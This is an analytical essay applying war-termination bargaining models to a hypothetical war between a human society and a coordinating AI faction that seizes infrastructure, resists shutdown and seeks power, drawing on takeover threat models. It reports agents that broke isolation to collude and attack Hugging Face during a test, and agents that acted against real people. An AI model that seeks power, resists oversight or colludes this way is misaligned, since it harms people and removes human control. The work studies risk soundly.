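# When a Human Society Should Concede to a Stronger AI Faction

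## What it means to concede to an AI faction

A society that is losing a war must decide whether to fight on or give the stronger side some of what it wants. Historians and political scientists have studied that decision in wars between states and in civil wars. It could also arise in a war against AI systems, where the losing society would know much less about its enemy and have no earlier wars against AI to learn from.

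Suppose that a country of forty million people has been at war with a group of AI systems for five months. The systems run in data centres in a dozen countries and keep so many copies of themselves that no single strike would remove them. Several of the data centres are in large cities. The systems control the electricity grid in the northern half of the country, where hospitals run on generators and the water is no longer safe to drink. The army still holds the capital, two ports and the sites from which it could cut the cables and power lines that much of the systems' computing depends on. The general staff puts the chance of victory at about one in twenty and expects another year of fighting to kill two million people, most through cold, thirst and untreated illness. The systems then offer to restore power and water and leave the government in office if it hands over the rest of the grid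 and stops attacking data centres. The government can accept, refuse, or hold out for better terms while it can still threaten to cut the cables. It cannot know whether the systems will keep their word in three years' time, when they may no longer need those cables.

The enemy in this example is an AI faction, meaning a group of AI systems that acts together, has aims that conflict with a human society's, and can use force or sabotage to pursue them. The society could be one state, as here, or an alliance, or most of humanity.

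### Concession and surrender

A concession means giving up some or all of what the two sides are fighting over in order to stop the fighting. A surrender is a concession that also ends the society's organised ability to resist. In the example, the systems ask for a concession short of surrender, because the government would lose the grid but keep its army, and could resume the war if the power stayed off. If the systems had also told the army to disband and leave the cable sites, they would have been asking for a surrender. A weaker side's leverage is whatever it can still withhold from the stronger side and whatever harm it can still do, and a surrender gives up nearly all of that leverage at once.

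In return, the society gets terms, which are promises. The military historian Hew Strachan (2026) points out in *How do wars end?* that terms have varied widely. The least a victor can offer is to spare the lives of those who give up. Bismarck offered Austria far more after Prussia beat it in 1866. Even the "unconditional" surrenders of 1945 involved some bargaining. The Japanese government received an assurance that the emperor would stay, and the Allies dealt with Karl Dönitz, Hitler's appointed successor, because he had a little authority. So a demand for surrender without terms may be an opening position in a negotiation.

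An armistice is one of several other events that can look like surrender. It stops the fighting but can leave the dispute unresolved. In the usual example, the Korean armistice of 1953, both sides kept their armies and neither gave up its claim. An armistice can include concessions, even crippling ones, but does not require them.

A society does not concede when one of its commanders capitulates, because its government has not surrendered. Friedrich Paulus led a German army into captivity at Stalingrad in 1943, and Arthur Percival a British one at Singapore in 1942, and both countries fought on. After the Prussian victory at Sedan in 1870, Napoleon III accepted defeat and lost his throne, but the French kept fighting. Wars with an AI faction might follow the same pattern. If so, the faction could beat an army or take over a country's networks and still have no one's agreement to stop fighting.

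A war that ends in total destruction involves no exchange between the two sides. When Melos fell to Athens in 416 BC, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Rome did much the same to Carthage in 146 BC. Surrender differs from these cases only if the victor keeps its promise to let the losing society survive. A society that agrees to lay down its arms can't tell, on the day it signs, whether the victor will keep that promise.

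Strachan also separates ending a war from removing what caused it. Scholars of international relations call the first conflict termination and the second conflict resolution. A concession does only the first. In the example, the country and the AI systems would stop killing people over the grid and the computing, but they would still disagree about who should control them.

### How much a society might give up

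The smallest concession meets a single demand and leaves everything else as it was. The AI faction might demand that the society stop shutting down a certain family of systems, or that it release a stock of chips. Even a small demand can have large consequences. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein names two likely disputes, over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether humans keep an off-switch. Giving way on either would strengthen the AI faction in every later dispute.

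A larger concession is to share control of something the society can't do without, such as the grid, the ports or the payment system. The offer in the example is of this kind. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith considers how people could end up in this position. An AI system might have made so many back-up copies that only an extreme "reset", such as shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer, would remove them all. Or it might hold weapons that would make further conflict ruinous. People might then confine it to some limited domain, or reach a compromise under which they keep part of their power. Carlsmith doesn't treat such an arrangement as stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to gather more power and would find opportunities to do so as long as it was around.

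A concession becomes a surrender when it includes disarmament. Disarming for a human enemy means handing over tanks, aircraft and warheads. An AI faction would probably require a society to give up the means to cut power to data centres, sever cables, stop making chips and carry out the reset that Carlsmith describes. Much of that equipment is civilian, and the society needs it to live. Neither side could easily tell when the disarmament was complete, so the AI faction might remain suspicious of a society that had honestly given up.

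At the far end the society no longer governs itself. The AI faction makes the laws, or chooses the people who make them.

These steps don't always come in order. A society can lose its army but keep its courts, and a government can stay in office while someone else decides which towns get electricity. But it makes sense to think of the steps as a scale, because each concession tends to leave a society with less leverage to refuse the next demand. For example, a society that has shared its power grid is in a worse position to refuse disarmament.

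Whether a concession is a good outcome also depends on what it is compared with. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) studies the bargains that humans could expect from a much more capable AI. He observes that an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met, because bargaining protects a party only against doing worse than it would if the talks failed. That is little protection for a country losing a war, which would fare badly without a deal. Calling a concession the better choice means that it is better than fighting on, and such a settlement can still be a disaster compared with the year before the war.

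### What the AI side would be

Goldstein describes the AI side as having goals that conflict with those of humans, the ability to reason strategically, and roughly human-level power.

There are two reasons to expect an AI faction's goals to conflict with human goals. First, AI companies are trying to build systems that carry out long plans on their own, and such a system behaves as if it has goals. Developers can't simply write those goals in. The system picks them up during training, and they may differ from what the developers intended. The second reason is more general, and researchers call it instrumental convergence: more power, autonomy and resources help with almost any goal, and people already hold most of the resources. Goldstein takes strategic reasoning to be the ability to predict what others will decide and use those predictions in one's own plans. This ability matters for concession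 because an offer of terms is pointless unless the other side can understand it, weigh it against fighting, and foresee how the people who made it will react to a refusal.

In this account, human-level power means a range of human abilities broad enough to mount cyberattacks, drone attacks, or attacks with chemical or biological weapons. Much weaker systems would pose little danger.

Goldstein thinks that many separate AI systems might form a government that lets them act together. They could begin with small joint actions, such as a strike at a company that employs AI workers, then pool money for shared projects, vote online, and arrange to protect one another. Those arrangements could grow into something like a police force and eventually raise taxes. But AI systems could also fight a war without a government. Most wars today are civil wars, and AI systems inside an existing state could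 fight one, perhaps as loosely coordinated guerrillas. Goldstein counts any large, violent and sustained conflict fought for a goal as a war, so the account covers a single powerful agent, a swarm of identical ones, and a corporation or union of different ones.

How the faction is organized matters to a society that wants to concede, perhaps more than it does to Goldstein's question of how wars start. A state that surrenders wants to know who will order the attacks to stop. A government of AI systems could presumably give that order. A swarm of loosely connected systems might have no member whose promise binds the rest, in which case the society would have nobody to concede to.

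Goldstein leaves out systems that are vastly stronger than humans because they would have little reason to bargain. Enemies can bargain because fighting harms both sides, so a deal can leave each better off. As the gap in power grows, the harm to the stronger side shrinks towards nothing, and so does its reason to make concessions for peace. Similarly, in Mohseni's model, the damage humans can do counts for less as the AI's capability grows, because the model measures that damage against everything the AI could produce.

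*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) takes up the case that Goldstein puts aside, and starts from the claim that hostile goals and an enormous gap in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe. It begins with humans who can credibly punish a superintelligent system, then weakens their position in three steps. In the first, the system is too strong to punish but competes with rivals for what humans produce. In the second, it has no rivals. In the third and bleakest, it also has no long-term stake in humanity. A system that humans cannot punish can therefore still have a reason to keep them alive and working.

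Goldstein's account seems to be limited less by how intelligent an AI system is than by how much it would lose in a war. Goldstein presumably partly agrees, since the list of possible AI combatants includes a lone superintelligent agent. A system could be smarter than every living general and still lose a great deal in a war if people controlled the power stations. The society in the example would probably lose, but it could inflict heavy losses on the AI systems. Without the cables and ports, it would have nothing left to bargain with. Its government might still do better by not resisting, but that would depend on what the AI systems happened to want.

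### Where things stand, and what people have written

As of December 2026 no war of this kind has happened, but AI agents have acted together without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The agents acted collectively without a government, but they were pursuing a test score and were far from being a faction with demands to make of a country.

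Most writing on conflict between humans and AI is about how it would begin. Goldstein asks why the two sides might fail to strike a bargain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a trap in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand, AI expects humans to try to shut it down, and each has a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a similar situation as a simple game. Humans either trust the AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would be worse off fighting, trust and cooperation can be stable. If it would do at least as well by fighting, the only stable outcome is a clash, which badly harms both sides. The game ends there, so neither side can later stop the fighting.

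Other work is about deals made before any violence. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument that an AI able to try for power, but unsure of success, might cooperate if given the option. Mohseni instead asks how good a peaceful bargain would be for humans compared with life before AI.

Much less has been written about how a war against AI ends. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story that continues past the end of such a war. Two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. Somewhere between a few percent and half of humanity accepts them as the new government, and the war that follows is fought largely between humans. The side allied with the AI systems wins. The survivors lead pleasant lives under AI rule until the systems have built an economy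 that doesn't need people, and then the systems kill them. The story is a memorable warning about surrender, but it is one imagined course of events. Critch and Tsimerman offer it to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, and they don't discuss whether those who resisted should have stopped sooner, or on what terms. No published work appears to address that question for a war against AI.

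Even for wars between humans, Strachan calls the literature on how wars end under-developed compared with the literature on their causes. One of the standard works is Paul Kecskemeti's *Strategic Surrender* (1958), which examines four major surrenders of the Second World War and their implications for an age of thermonuclear weapons. In August 1958, the United States Congress passed a ban, proposed by Senator Richard Russell, on government funding for research into an American surrender. According to American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004), Russell believed that Americans would rather die on their feet than live on their knees.

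*Title 50* of the U.S. Code still bars federal money from going to any study or plan of when, how or in what circumstances the government should surrender the country to "any foreign power", or to the salary of an official who proposes such a study or plan. The legislators who passed the ban in 1958 had no reason to settle whether an AI faction with no territory and no recognised government would count as a foreign power.

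## When conceding is better than fighting on

In the simplest case, a society decides as a single person would, knows its chance of winning, and can trust the AI faction to keep the terms it offers. Real governments quarrel, misjudge the odds and have good reason to doubt an enemy's promises, but the simple case gives a definite answer and shows which facts that answer depends on.

### The settlements both sides would prefer to war

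In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why two sides fight when war harms both and they would do better to agree at the start on whatever outcome the war would produce. Fearon argues that the common answer, that each side thought the war worth fighting, is not enough, because a war can be worth fighting for both sides and still be worse for both than some deal they could have made.

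In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them, because the average winnings are $50 and the fight costs $20. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting. These splits are called the bargaining range.

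*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) uses a model in which war destroys a fraction of what the two sides are fighting over, and this model is easy to apply to humans and an AI faction. Call the total value of the stakes 1, and let p be the humans' chance of winning and d the fraction that war destroys. The humans hold 1 − d if they win and nothing if they lose, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to them on average. They should accept any share above that.

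The AI faction wins with probability 1 − p, so fighting is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to it. It should be willing to give up everything beyond that amount, and the most it will offer the humans is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (Goldstein applies the same model to humans and AI, but one sentence there gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is the share the AI side would insist on keeping.)

Suppose a society has a one in ten chance of winning a war that would destroy 30% of the stakes. Fighting is worth 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 to the humans and 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to the AI faction, so the bargaining range for the human share runs from 0.07 to 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. The range is 0.30 wide because the two sides are bargaining over how to divide what the war would destroy, and its width always equals that fraction, whatever the odds of winning.

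Where a deal falls within the range depends on how the two sides bargain. In Powell's simplest game, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and captures everything that peace saves. An AI faction in that position would offer the humans just over 0.07. Mohseni instead uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash, under which the deal maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, meaning what each would end up with if they reached no settlement. With equal bargaining power, the humans in the example would get 0.22. If the AI faction had nine times their bargaining power, they would get 0.10. Doubling the humans' chance of victory from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the least they should accept only from 0.07 to 0.14. A society that can't do much about its odds of winning may therefore still gain a lot by negotiating well.

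Fearon needs a few assumptions to show that a range exists. There must be one true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently (such disagreements can keep them from finding the range, as the next section explains). Neither side can be risk-seeking, so each must like a sure half of the stakes at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thinks this describes most leaders, who want to keep their territory and power, with Hitler as a possible exception. Nobody knows whether it would describe an AI faction. A faction that placed almost no value on partly reaching its goal might prefer the gamble of fighting to any settlement the humans could live with.

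The stakes must also be divisible. Fearon thinks they usually are, because the sides can add money or link one dispute to another. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. A society and an AI faction could divide a power grid by region or by hours of the day. If something can't be split, the two sides could draw lots for it, as Mafia families have done for construction contracts. A lottery that gave the humans one chance in ten of getting everything would be worth 0.10 to them and 0.90 to the AI faction. Both sides would do better than in a war, because a lottery destroys nothing. Powell concludes that a settlement both sides prefer exists even when the stakes can't be divided, and that the hard part is getting them to stick to it.

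Powell concludes that if fighting destroys anything at all, and a side knows exactly what its enemy would accept, that side does better to concede that much than to fight, however large the concession.

In the 1930s, Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, the British government became more confident about what sort of enemy it faced and more willing to fight. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east. According to the model, better knowledge of the enemy should have made a deal easier, but it made war more likely. Powell thinks this is a sign that the model leaves something out. Powell's explanation is that some settlements fail because one side can't trust the other to keep them, which a later section covers. So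 the model's result holds for a society that trusts the enemy to keep the terms, but it doesn't justify conceding to an enemy that will make further demands.

### Why a stronger enemy would offer anything

In the example above, the AI faction has more to save by talking than the humans do, even though its 90% chance of winning means it could refuse. It is likely to own whatever survives the war, so most of the expected damage falls on it. Of the 0.30 that war destroys, the AI faction loses 0.27 on average and the humans lose 0.03. *Why Wars End* (Oberst 1992) quotes Paul Kecskemeti making a similar point about surrender in wars between states. By surrendering, the loser avoids a final rout, and the winner gets what it wanted without fighting a last battle.

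This reasoning holds only if the war would destroy things the stronger side wants. An invading army usually wants a province's bridges and factories intact. An AI faction might want power stations and chip plants but have no use for hospitals, homes or the people in them.

Fearon's own version of the model can account for this because it gives each side a separate cost of war. If the humans' cost is c_H and the AI faction's is c_A, the range for the human share runs from p − c_H to p + c_A. If the humans' chance of winning stays at 0.1 and the war would cost the AI faction just 0.02 of the stakes, the most the faction will offer falls from 0.37 to 0.12, however many people the war would kill. Fearon was writing about states, so applying the formula to AI is an inference. If it holds, a high human death toll gives a society more reason to want peace but doesn't help it get good terms, unless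 the faction would rather have those people alive. The society in the earlier example gets its terms because it can cut cables.

The costs in Fearon's formula are also relative to what each side hopes to win. Losing ten data centres matters a great deal to a faction that wants one country's grid, but much less to one that expects to control the world's industry if it wins.

The lower limit can fall below zero. If the humans' chance of winning is 0.1 and the war would do them 0.4 in harm, fighting is worth −0.3 to them, and they would do better to hand over everything in dispute for nothing. This can't happen in Powell's version, where war destroys only the things in dispute. It could easily happen in a dispute over a power grid if fighting would kill two million people. A faction that understood the society's position would have little reason to offer more than an end to its attacks, unless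 the society could still do it serious damage.

An AI faction might also give up resources because it needs people. In Mohseni's model, an AI that could produce only 40% as much without human labour and infrastructure would give up as much as 60% of all resources to keep people working, even if the fighting itself did no damage. If the AI no longer needed people but they could still inflict damage worth 5% of its output, it would give up at most 5%. Mohseni derives these limits but assumes that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable. If that is right, a society that is losing to a faction which still relies on human repair crews has more bargaining power than the fighting suggests, but should expect that power to decline.

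### The choice in the middle of a war

By the time a government seriously considers conceding, people have been dying for months and the enemy has usually made a specific offer. The same kind of reasoning still applies, because the bargaining model treats the start of a war, the fighting and the settlement as parts of one long negotiation (Reiter, 2004, *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War*).

The government has to put a value on three outcomes: winning (V_W), the terms now on offer (V_T), and whatever the society would end up with if it fought on and lost (V_L). Let p be the chance of winning from this point, and D the further losses the society expects before the war ends, whoever wins. The three values and D have to be in the same unit. Lives will do for now, although people also fight for things that are hard to convert into lives.

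Conceding is worth V_T. Fighting on is worth

pV_W + (1 − p)V_L − D.

The society should concede when V_T is at least as large as this. To see what that requires, write V_T as pV_T + (1 − p)V_T and collect the terms that involve victory on one side:

p(V_W − V_T) ≤ D + (1 − p)(V_T − V_L).

The left side is the expected gain from fighting on, which is the chance of victory times how much better victory would be than the offer. The right side is the further losses from fighting plus the risk of ending up with a worse deal than today's offer.

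Suppose a large society has a 5% chance of winning, fighting on would kill 5 million more people, and a late defeat would bring the same terms as conceding now. The last part of the formula is then zero, so fighting on makes sense only if victory is worth over 100 million lives more than the terms, because 5% of that difference must exceed the 5 million lives lost.

The same calculation applies to the country of forty million people whose general staff expects a one-in-twenty chance of winning and two million further deaths. If losing later would bring the same terms, victory must be worth over 40 million lives more than the offer, the country's whole population. The government should therefore refuse only if it thinks life under the terms would be about as bad as everyone in the country dying. An offer to restore power and water and leave the government in office is far less bad than that,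 if the AI systems keep to it. Some people would still rather die than live under such terms, and a later section covers how far a government may act on that view.

These thresholds change a lot if losing later brings different terms from conceding now. If the large society would get a deal worth 10 million lives less by losing later, the expected loss from fighting on rises from 5 million to 14.5 million lives, and victory must be worth over 290 million lives more than the present offer. But a stubborn defence may also bring better terms, by convincing the enemy that a final assault would mean heavy losses. If holding out improved the eventual terms by more than about 5.3 million lives, the society should fight on even if victory were worth no more than the present offer. Oberst, a US Army lieutenant colonel writing at the Army War College, warns of the more familiar danger that a side which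 holds out until its position is hopeless will have nothing left to bargain with.

Oberst sets out an equivalent rule and illustrates it with a country that has an even chance of improving its outcome from 4 to 10 or seeing it fall to 2, with a cost of 1 for continuing. The country should fight on, because the expected gain of 3 exceeds the expected loss of 1 plus the cost of 1. If the bad outcome is −4 instead of 2, it should stop, even though the odds of success are the same. Oberst offers the formula as a description of how a sensible leader would think, and doesn't expect anyone to run a war by putting numbers into it.

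A government that waits for proof that victory is impossible will often have waited too long. Kecskemeti suggested that the loser should stop once it can no longer reverse the military trend. Oberst points out that this is the extreme case, in which the chance of a better outcome is zero. Long before then, the chance may have become too small to justify the losses from fighting on.

Language models faced a simple version of this choice in *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game in which a win was worth 3 points and an agreed peace gave each side 1. If defeat scores nothing and fighting itself loses no points, a player should refuse peace whenever its chance of winning is above one in three. According to the paper, the models made 14 peace proposals and only one led to peace, in a match where a model that was behind chose a certain point over a chance at three. The refusals were reasonable for any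 player that thought it had a good chance of winning. They are weak evidence about a real AI faction, because no one in the game died and the scoring rules set the value of peace.

### Why past deaths do not count

The formula has no term for people who have already died, because their deaths don't affect the comparison. If 600,000 people were killed before the offer arrived, that loss is the same whether the government concedes or fights on. Economists call such losses sunk costs.

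Oberst leaves past losses out of the calculation for this reason but, citing the political scientist Paul Pillar, notes that they lead people to place a higher value on their war aims, because it is painful to believe that so many died for something minor. The higher value then seems to justify further losses. In the formula, V_W rises as casualties mount, although victory would bring the society no more than it would have before.

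Past losses matter as evidence. An army that has lost half its drones in a month is less likely to win and should expect heavier losses in the next month, and it should consider both when deciding whether to concede. Failed offensives are evidence too. Suppose that each offensive loses a million lives and has a 5% chance of winning the war, and that victory is worth 30 million lives more than the terms. If the terms don't get worse in the meantime, the first offensive is worth trying, because 5% of 30 million is 1.5 million, which is more than the million lives lost. If it fails, a second is worth trying for the same reason, and then a third, as long as the chance of winning is still 5%. But after ten failures a sensible general staff would estimate a much lower chance, and an eleventh offensive would no longer be worth trying.

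Ignoring sunk costs doesn't always favour peace. A government that was foolish to enter a war and has wasted many lives in it may still be right to continue if victory is close and the terms on offer are terrible.

### When it is worth waiting

Besides conceding now or fighting to the end, a government can fight on for a month and then decide. This keeps both options open, whereas surrendering permanently rules out fighting.

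Waiting is valuable when later events might change the decision. An ally might enter the war, or engineers might find a flaw in the systems the AI faction runs on. Outside powers have rescued losing sides before. Oberst cites 1973, when superpower intervention and United Nations negotiations kept Israel from consolidating its victory over Egypt.

Suppose the large society from the earlier example has a 5% chance of winning, would suffer 5 million more deaths by fighting to the end, and values victory at 50 million lives more than the terms. Fighting to the end is a mistake, because the expected gain is 2.5 million lives (5% of 50 million), less than the 5 million lost. But suppose that most of that 5% depends on an ally who will decide within a month whether to join. There is a 5% chance that the ally will join. The chance of victory would then be 60%, compared with about 2% without the ally.

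If the ally joins, fighting on is better than conceding by 25 million lives (60% of 50 million, minus the 5 million deaths still to come). A 5% chance of the ally joining is therefore worth 1.25 million lives. If waiting a month would lead to 300,000 deaths, the society should wait, and concede if the ally stays out, even though fighting to the end would be wrong on today's odds.

In this example, waiting the month is no longer worthwhile if the society expects the offer to worsen by the equivalent of more than about a million lives if no ally comes. An AI faction's terms might worsen quickly. Goldstein expects AI systems to become more likely to win over time, as they gain data and computing power and perhaps improve themselves. A month that would make little difference in a war between two states might be enough for the faction to replace the cables that the society was threatening to cut.

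A government can misuse the argument for delay, because it can always say that its position may improve. To justify waiting, it should be able to name the event it is waiting for, estimate roughly how likely that event is, and give a date by which it will know whether the event has happened. For example, an alliance vote scheduled for the 14th is a reason to wait until then.

A limited concession can keep some of the value of waiting. The country in the example could hand over the grid but keep its army and the cable sites, which it could still use if an ally appeared next year. Such terms are therefore worth more than they look, and a faction that realises this will presumably offer less in return for them.

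### Why a losing side's troubles may not bring peace

A war can continue even when both sides know exactly who is losing. Wittman (1979) shows why in *How a War Ends*. As the loser's chance of victory falls, the loser will settle for less, but the winner's chance rises, so the winner wants more. The two sides may therefore be as far from agreement as before.

The numbers from the bargaining model show the same thing:

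| Humans' chance of winning | Fraction that war destroys | Least the humans should accept | Most the AI faction should offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

When the humans' chance of winning drops from 0.3 to 0.1, their minimum and the AI faction's maximum both fall by 0.14, so the range moves down without getting wider. A government that turned down a share of 0.45 when its chance was 0.3 can't expect to get that offer again once its chance has fallen to 0.1, because the faction then has no reason to offer more than 0.37.

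Wittman's example is the Korean War, in which the United Nations side enlarged its aims after a successful counter-offensive. Oberst agrees that this happens but objects to treating it as a law, because a winning side can keep its aims limited, as the American-led coalition did in the Gulf War of 1991. Wittman concludes only that a higher chance of victory for one side may not make a settlement more likely.

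Even when a deal would benefit both sides, Wittman notes that each may keep fighting in the hope of a larger share of the gains. A society and an AI faction could both know that any settlement between 0.07 and 0.37 is better than war, and still keep fighting because one is holding out for 0.30 and the other has offered 0.10.

Wittman also finds that reducing the level of fighting may prolong a war. The last row of the table suggests why. If war destroys only a tenth of the stakes, peace saves less, and the range shrinks from 0.30 to 0.10. Suppose that the AI systems restored power to hospitals in the northern half of the country during talks, and that expected deaths over the next year fell from two million to 200,000. If the government still had a one-in-twenty chance of winning, and a late defeat still brought the same terms, victory would need to be worth only 4 million lives more than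 those terms to justify fighting on. The government would have much less reason to accept the offer, and the war could go on for years.

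## Judging whether the war is lost

A government weighing an offer needs to know its chance of winning but can only estimate it. The AI faction has its own estimate. If the two estimates are far enough apart, no settlement will look better than war to both sides.

Powell's version of the bargaining model shows how far apart they can be. Let p_H be the humans' estimate of their own chance of winning, and p_A the AI faction's estimate of that same chance. The humans want at least p_H(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys, and the faction will offer at most 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − d). A deal is possible only if

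p_H − p_A ≤ d/(1 − d).

If war would destroy 30% of the stakes, a deal is still possible when the humans rate their chance of winning up to 43 percentage points higher than the faction rates it. If war would destroy only 10%, the limit is 11 points. If the humans rate their chance lower than the faction does, a deal is always possible, though they may accept much less than they could have got.

### How fighting changes the estimates

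The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars start because both sides expect to win. If that is right, a war should end once fighting shows one side that it was wrong. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued in 2000 that fighting supplies information that bargaining alone can't. In Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's 2002 model, an attacker may underestimate the defender, and the defender then fights to prove that it needn't concede so much.

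Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) requires less agreement for peace than Blainey does. The two sides only have to agree roughly on how likely each outcome is, not on who will win, because they would then learn little from more fighting. Two enemies who both give the weaker side one chance in five of winning can settle while that side still has an army.

In Slantchev's model, the sides take turns making offers, and each refusal leads to a battle. A battle is an imperfect sign of strength, because a strong army sometimes loses, but neither side can fake a win. Refusing an offer can reveal more than a battle does, but a weak side may refuse in order to look strong. It can't keep that up for long, because it goes on losing battles. Slantchev (2006) corrected an error in the result in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* about how quickly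 the talks reveal a side's strength. The effect of a battle on beliefs doesn't depend on that result, because it follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose the humans have a 70% chance of winning the war if the AI faction is weak and a 10% chance if it is strong. The faction is strong and knows it, but the humans think it is 90% likely to be weak, so they put their chance of victory at 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. If war destroys 30% of the stakes, the humans will want at least 45% of the stakes to settle and the faction will offer at most 37%, so they fight.

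The humans would win 60% of battles against a weak faction and 20% against a strong one. The odds that the faction is weak start at 9 to 1. The humans then lose the first battle, which is twice as likely against a strong faction (80% versus 40%), so the odds fall to 4.5 to 1.

| Battles lost | Odds that the faction is weak | Humans' estimate of winning the war | Least they will accept | Most the faction will offer |
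|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.125 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

After the second defeat a deal becomes possible, although the humans still think they are slightly more likely to win than lose. The table leaves out that each defeat also reduces their real chances of winning, which would lower the faction's best offer too. Wittman described this effect, and Slantchev's model includes both effects.

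### What past wars show

If two sides learn about each other by fighting, they should be more likely to settle the more they have fought. Weisiger tested this in *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), using new data on when each country suffered its battle deaths in every interstate war in the Correlates of War, a standard list that starts in 1816. Weisiger concludes that settlement becomes more likely as fighting accumulates, and that countries are more likely to make concessions when their battlefield results have worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting don't have this effect. Slantchev's *How Initiators End Their Wars* (2004) covers 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 and finds that wars tended to last longer when there was more uncertainty at the outset.

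Evidence from individual battles fits the theory less well. Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, used US Army data on 379 battles from fifteen twentieth-century wars, which Ramsay divided into 35 pairs of enemies. If the main effect of battles were to show the two sides who would win, the chance of a war ending after any given battle should keep rising as the days of combat add up. Instead, it rose for the first 30 or 40 days of battle, fell over a long stretch, and rose again only in the longest wars, presumably because one side was exhausted.

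Ramsay attributes this to the first weeks weeding out countries that were bluffing and never wanted a long war. The enemies still fighting after that learn little more about each other. The data mostly cover wars involving Western powers or Israel and leave out naval battles. The pattern also becomes less certain when Ramsay allows for differences between wars.

Weisiger finds in *Logics of War* that leaders who wrongly expect an easy victory usually learn their mistake quickly and with fairly small losses. In 1866, one battle settled the war between Prussia and Austria, which lasted less than two months. This learning explains why many wars are short, but it is a poor explanation for the few that last for years. If the same holds for a war against AI, a society that has been losing for many months probably has some other reason for not settling, such as distrust of the terms.

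### False hope and early despair

In the worked example, even a strong faction loses one battle in five. If the humans won the third battle instead of losing it, the odds that the faction was weak would triple, from 2.25:1 to 6.75:1. The humans would again want more than the faction would offer, and the war would continue because of one lucky win. Some governments also ignore bad news for reasons that have more to do with the leader's future than with the evidence.

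The opposite mistake is to give up too early. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, experts forecast that Kyiv would fall within the week. Neilsen (2023), in *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?*, recounts that two days after the invasion, world leaders urged President Volodymyr Zelenskyy to leave and offered to help him do so. He stayed, and a year later his government still held Kyiv and its forces had retaken land from the Russians.

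Neilsen thinks such assessments cover material factors, such as military strength, money, technology and experience, but omit morale and outside help. Much of Ukraine's outside help came only after the war began, including about $50 billion in lethal aid from the United States, which probably wouldn't have sent it if Ukraine's government had fled. Ukraine's chances therefore depended partly on whether it chose to fight, which a count of tanks on the first day could not measure. Russia made the opposite error by overrating its own army.

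The case doesn't settle whether fighting was worth the harm. By the time Neilsen wrote, the war had caused 18,000 Ukrainian civilian casualties and killed up to 13,000 Ukrainian soldiers. The case is also famous because the forecasts failed, and people tend to forget the times when experts correctly predicted a quick defeat. A single country at war with an AI faction might hope for similar help, but a society that included most of humanity would have no one outside it to ask.

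A society that overestimates its chances tends to discover its mistake by fighting, though people die in the process, whereas a society that surrenders too early gets no further evidence about whether it could have held out. For example, if Kyiv had surrendered on the third day of Russia's 2022 invasion, the forecasts that it would fall quickly would have looked right.

Reversing the worked example shows what the humans can lose by overestimating the faction. Suppose they are 90% sure the faction is strong when it is really weak. They put their chance of victory at 0.16 and would accept a share of 0.11, although fighting is actually worth 0.49 to them. Winning a single battle would raise their estimate to 0.25, but they would have to fight at least one first.

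### Why humans and an AI faction might not converge

Goldstein expects the two sides' estimates to differ unusually widely in a war between humans and AI. Goldstein considers the objection that if victory is hard to predict, it may be equally hard for both sides, leaving them uncertain in the same way. Goldstein replies that the two sides may reason differently, that humans are likely to be overconfident, and that each side will bluff. Events in 2026 support some parts of this argument much better than others.

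Humans and AI have no earlier wars to learn from, as human enemies often do, but there is now some evidence of AI agents acting against people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test in which AI agents went well outside their task and took sustained action against real people. It was one of several such incidents in the industry, including the attack on Hugging Face. Security teams can study these incidents, but the agents were working on test tasks, so a general staff could learn little from them about how AI systems would fight a country for months.

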